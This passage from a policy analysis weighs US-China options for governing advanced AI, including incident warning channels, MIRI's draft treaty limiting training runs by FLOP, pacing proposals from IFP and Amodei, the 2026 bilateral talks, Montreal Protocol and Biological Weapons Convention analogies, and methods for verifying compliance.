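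| Misaligned systems abroad | Speed up a joint response, if the developer notices and admits the problem | Gives safety research more time, but misses what the tests can't detect | Prevents the most dangerous systems, unless someone cheats |
| Attacks on shared infrastructure | Help officials tell an accident from an attack | Gives defenders a longer head start | Does little about models that attackers already have |
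| Race pressure | Have almost no effect | Reduces it, if each side can see the other waiting | Removes most of it, but makes a secret project more valuable |

Two governments would need only a few officials and a secure line to start a warning channel. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, one might have let American and Chinese officials compare evidence before either side blamed the other. But a channel works only if someone notices the accident, admits it and answers the call. Developers missed some of the 2026 testing incidents for months. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary.

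Joint pacing would require the parties to agree on tests for dangerous abilities and on what a developer must do when a model reaches a threshold. Each side would probably test its own models, because neither would hand its best one to the other. A dishonest developer could then test a weakened copy. Observers could check for this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the tested model with that of the model in use, but they would need access to the computers that run it.

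Agreements among rivals could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's model of three laboratories, the pace that was best for the three as a group removed most of that risk.

### The draft treaty for a halt

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that works on the dangers of superintelligence, published a draft treaty to delay its creation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence. The treaty would postpone superintelligence until someone solves alignment, which could take decades. People could keep using current AI systems in the meantime.

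The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a training run uses:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No restriction |

An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. In about a month, 1,000 such chips could complete a run at the upper limit of 10²⁴ operations, and ten could complete a run at the lower limit of 10²². Both runs are small by the standards of the leading laboratories. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, used about four times the upper limit. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

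Better algorithms would weaken these limits. If they cut the computing power needed threefold a year, then after 4.2 years a run too small to need approval could match what 10²⁴ operations achieve today. At the disputed 60-fold rate, this would take about 14 months. The parties could lower the limits, but they would soon have to monitor very small groups of chips. The draft therefore also prohibits research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Interviews and whistleblowers would help enforce this ban, but governments would probably find it the hardest part to check, and researchers would probably resent it most.

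The United States and China would form an executive council, which could later admit other states. The coalition would locate existing AI chips, gather them in monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. It would restrict chip exports and pressure states that refused to join.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might take about six months for the nearest Chinese company to catch up. If both countries paused without worldwide enforcement, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. These estimates support the argument for agreement, since China's participation would add more time than the United States could gain alone. The six-month estimate now looks optimistic, because the best Chinese open-weight model is three months behind.

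Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed treaty has serious drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could leak secrets. The monitoring could also help authoritarian governments. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. A government that put the chance at 0.1%, or expected better AI to cure many diseases, might decide differently. They also acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and they describe stages that could lead to one.

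### Proposals for pacing in 2026

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counts more than 1,300 signatories. The letter rests on the claims that companies are close to fully automating their research, that this would pose serious risks, and that having the option to pace it is a good response.

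IFP finds some evidence for the claim about automation. The research organization METR estimates that AI will be able to do over 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. But as of August 2026, Epoch AI's tests had not shown AI capabilities improving faster than before. IFP considers the other two claims harder to measure but serious enough to justify preparation.

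"Pacing" could mean anything from a short delay to a ban. IFP proposes a conditional version, in which governments would first identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks. If a laboratory crossed a threshold, governments would encourage it to move computing power and staff to other work, such as safety research, better defenses or new uses for existing models. Under this proposal, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

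IFP makes 23 recommendations, including at least $84 million a year for CAISI and joint work with China on guidelines and verification. It also wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, to give the United States more time and leverage. China may find it hard to see the joint work and the controls as parts of one cooperative policy. A government has less reason to help prepare a slowdown if it expects its rival to use the extra time to increase its lead.

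#### Amodei's plan and its critics

In September, Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic and warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sam Altman slowed OpenAI's development the same month, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports both decisions.

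In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed legislation for frontier laboratories. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Laboratories would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

A fixed wait slows development most when development is fastest. If a new generation takes six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days stretches that to eight or nine. If automation shortened a generation to one month, the same wait would stretch it to three or four months. But if only American laboratories waited, three waits of 60 days or two of 90 would use up a six-month lead. The United States could start the law alone, but it would be hard to sustain for long without something similar in China.

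Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules against competitors. The criticism has some merit, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a small company can. However, the waiting period would mostly burden the leading companies, since only they have much stronger models to hold back. The draft treaty suggests the opposite criticism, that the plan is too weak. Scher and colleagues think regulation can't make superintelligence safe while nobody, including the regulators, knows how to align it, and a three-month wait is unlikely to change that.

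### What the US-China talks have produced

The United States and China agreed to hold new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports former officials' view that such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China could hope to learn the same about the United States, so each government has a reason to attend but also to disclose little.

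The first session took place in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, and the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, but describes the summit as producing no major breakthroughs. The governments used different names for the dialogue, which the White House called "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government called "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

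On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would probably exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week later there was still no public word on who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Those details matter because an official who receives a warning at night needs to know whom to wake and whether to disconnect anything.

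When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global rules that could stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on its security risks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Gilad Abiri argued in an opinion piece published five days later, 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government seems to have reported a separate AI session in November.

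The most concrete result from Shenzhen was about military AI. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The word "major" may also exclude the small first exchanges of a flash war.

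Competition continued alongside the talks. On November 16, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new restrictions among the strains on the relationship. Bessent said keeping a technological lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet next in Miami in mid-December. So far the two governments have agreed on a warning channel and a principle about military force, but not on pacing.

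### The Montreal Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs then used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the parties have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could develop and sell substitutes. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Cheating could be profitable, but it didn't give any country power over another.

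Some people did cheat. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on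 contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

Many people in the Soviet program apparently believed that the United States was cheating too, although it had renounced biological weapons in 1969. Without inspections, the United States had no good way to convince them otherwise. Verification can therefore protect an honest state from suspicion, in addition to exposing cheating.

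Large training runs, like CFC production, depend on a few suppliers, in this case of chips and chipmaking machines. A coalition could refuse to supply countries that stayed out. But a government that expects superintelligence to bring military dominance would find existing models a poor substitute, and its temptation to build superintelligence would be closer to the one behind the Soviet program. Inspection is also difficult because the same chips can run a model for customers or train a forbidden one, much as the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon. Secret training also releases nothing that a neighbor can measure in the air.

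AI also leaves less time to catch cheating. Scientists took about six years to report the CFC-11 violation, which was tolerable because the ozone layer changes over decades. Six years of secret AI development could decide the outcome. An agreement that included inspections and covered only the largest data centers would still have a reasonable chance of resembling the Montreal Protocol. The more it tried to cover small clusters and research, the more it would resemble the Biological Weapons Convention.

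### What inspectors could detect today

Satellites, electricity records and sales data can reveal a data center that draws hundreds of megawatts. But the 1,000 chips needed to reach the draft treaty's upper limit in a month would draw only about 1.4 megawatts, including cooling. An ordinary factory can use that much, so satellite images would probably not distinguish a building housing those chips from a factory. A higher limit would be easier to verify but would permit more dangerous models.

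Inspectors would also have to find chips that states and companies already own. The Supermicro smuggling case involved $2.5 billion of servers. At $40,000 per chip, those servers would hold 62,500 chips, enough to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 11 hours at the H100's speed. China would have a similar problem with the United States, whose military and intelligence agencies would not readily say where all their computers are.

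Several imperfect detection methods could work fairly well together. Suppose chip sales records would reveal a secret data center half the time, and electricity data and whistleblowers would each reveal it 40% of the time. If the methods fail independently, at least one would succeed 82% of the time. But a state that made its own chips and generated its own power might defeat the first two, leaving only the 40% chance that a whistleblower would reveal the data center.

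Inspectors at a data center they know about need to find out what the chips are doing without copying valuable secrets. The owner could keep sealed records of the work, and inspectors could rerun randomly chosen pieces on a computer that both sides trust. If 2% of the recorded work were illegal, 100 random checks would find at least one example 87% of the time, but ten checks would find one only 18% of the time. This assumes that the records are complete and that inspectors can recognize a violation.

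Violations are getting harder to recognize. Scher and colleagues would first distinguish chips that run finished models from chips that train new ones. But in reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and the developer uses the best ones to improve it, so much of this training looks like ordinary use.

No rivals have yet tested such a system on each other. IFP wants CAISI and industry to build prototypes, offer prizes and construct a fully verifiable data center. It also wants intelligence agencies to improve monitoring that doesn't need a rival's cooperation. Governments could use today's methods to watch the largest sites, but not to rule out a modest secret project. They could start developing better methods before agreeing on any limits, because that work wouldn't commit anyone to a halt.

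### States that stay out and people who sign nothing

Scher and colleagues expect most countries to follow if the United States and China lead a coalition. The coalition could offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose sanctions if these incentives failed. This is plausible for countries that rely on imported chips. But India or France might object to rules that two rivals administer, especially if those rivals kept their existing models. A state could also earn money by hosting companies that wanted to avoid the restrictions.

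A partial agreement can still help. In the earlier example of four other parties, an undefended party whose own AI was perfectly safe faced an 18.5% risk. If three of the four signed and each cut its chance of causing a catastrophe from 5% to 1%, the risk would fall to 7.8%, with the fourth still at 5%. If the fourth took advantage of the others' restraint and raised its own chance to 8%, the risk would be 10.7%.

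Terrorists and criminals don't join international agreements, so an agreement can restrain them only through the states that do. Japan belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention when the cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993. Nobody is known to have become ill, because the cult had used a harmless vaccine strain. That was luck, but controls on who can obtain dangerous strains protect people in the same way, by keeping those strains from attackers.

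Comparable rules for AI could require developers to test models before publishing their weights and to protect any weights they keep private. Such rules could not recall models that are already available, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so defenses would still have to deal with anyone who misused them. Agreements between governments, including the voluntary UN norm on critical infrastructure, do little to stop a gang with $1,000 and a copy of such a model.

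### How defense makes an imperfect agreement workable

Defenses reduce the damage when a party stays out of an agreement or cheats on it. The table uses the same example, and in the last column one of the three signatories secretly keeps its chance of causing a catastrophe at 5%.

| Party A's defenses | No agreement | Three of the four others sign and comply | Three sign, but one cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
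| d = 0 | 18.5% | 7.8% | 11.5% |
| d = 0.5 | 9.6% | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| d = 0.9 | 2.0% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The cheat raises the risk by 3.7 percentage points when a party has no defenses, but by only 0.4 points when d is 0.9. A party with moderate defenses and a partly broken agreement is also safer than one with no defenses and an agreement that all three signatories keep.

Defenses can make cheating less attractive too. Suppose a state would gain G from secretly breaking an agreement and lose P if others caught it. Cheating does not pay if the chance of detection, p, satisfies

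p > G / (G + P)

Suppose a country gains 100 (G) if it cheats undetected and loses 50 (P) if it is caught. To deter cheating, inspectors must catch it more than 67% of the time. If rivals' defenses make a secret advantage less useful and lower G to 40, that threshold falls to 44%, and the parties could accept fewer inspections. But a country with much better defenses than its rival might fear punishment less, so P could fall as well. Sharing software fixes and medical countermeasures avoids part of this problem because it makes both sides harder to harm.

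An agreement also gives defenses more time to work. If joint rules delayed open-weight releases by three months, a five-month head start would become eight months. A warning channel could help both sides spot an attack earlier. Agreed visits could show that a new installation was a backup control center rather than preparation for an attack.

Mazarr combines restraint with defense in a strategy called "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and could work together on dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would improve its intelligence about AI progress, keep up with the other's technology and make its society more resilient. Mazarr does not expect the promises to remove all suspicion, but thinks they could be a basis for further measures. The plan centers on resilience and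 draws on the same Cold War logic as RAND's AGI Rideout strategy.

Mazarr's plan would be easier to begin than a verified halt. The United States could adopt the defensive measures at once, and either country could announce a policy of restraint without waiting for the other. But both countries would keep building more powerful systems and trying not to fall behind. The plan might reduce the fear of a surprise attack without giving anyone enough time to solve alignment. Buterin's hardware pause and MIRI's treaty would address that danger more directly, but they would be much harder politically.

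One part of Mazarr's plan, hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure to protect it from attack, could also get in the way of a deeper agreement, because the draft treaty would gather chips in places that inspectors can monitor. Governments could avoid most of this conflict by telling inspectors where data centers are and protecting the sites with guards, backup power and distant copies of important data. These data centers would be easier targets than hidden ones, so the promise not to attack them would have to come first.
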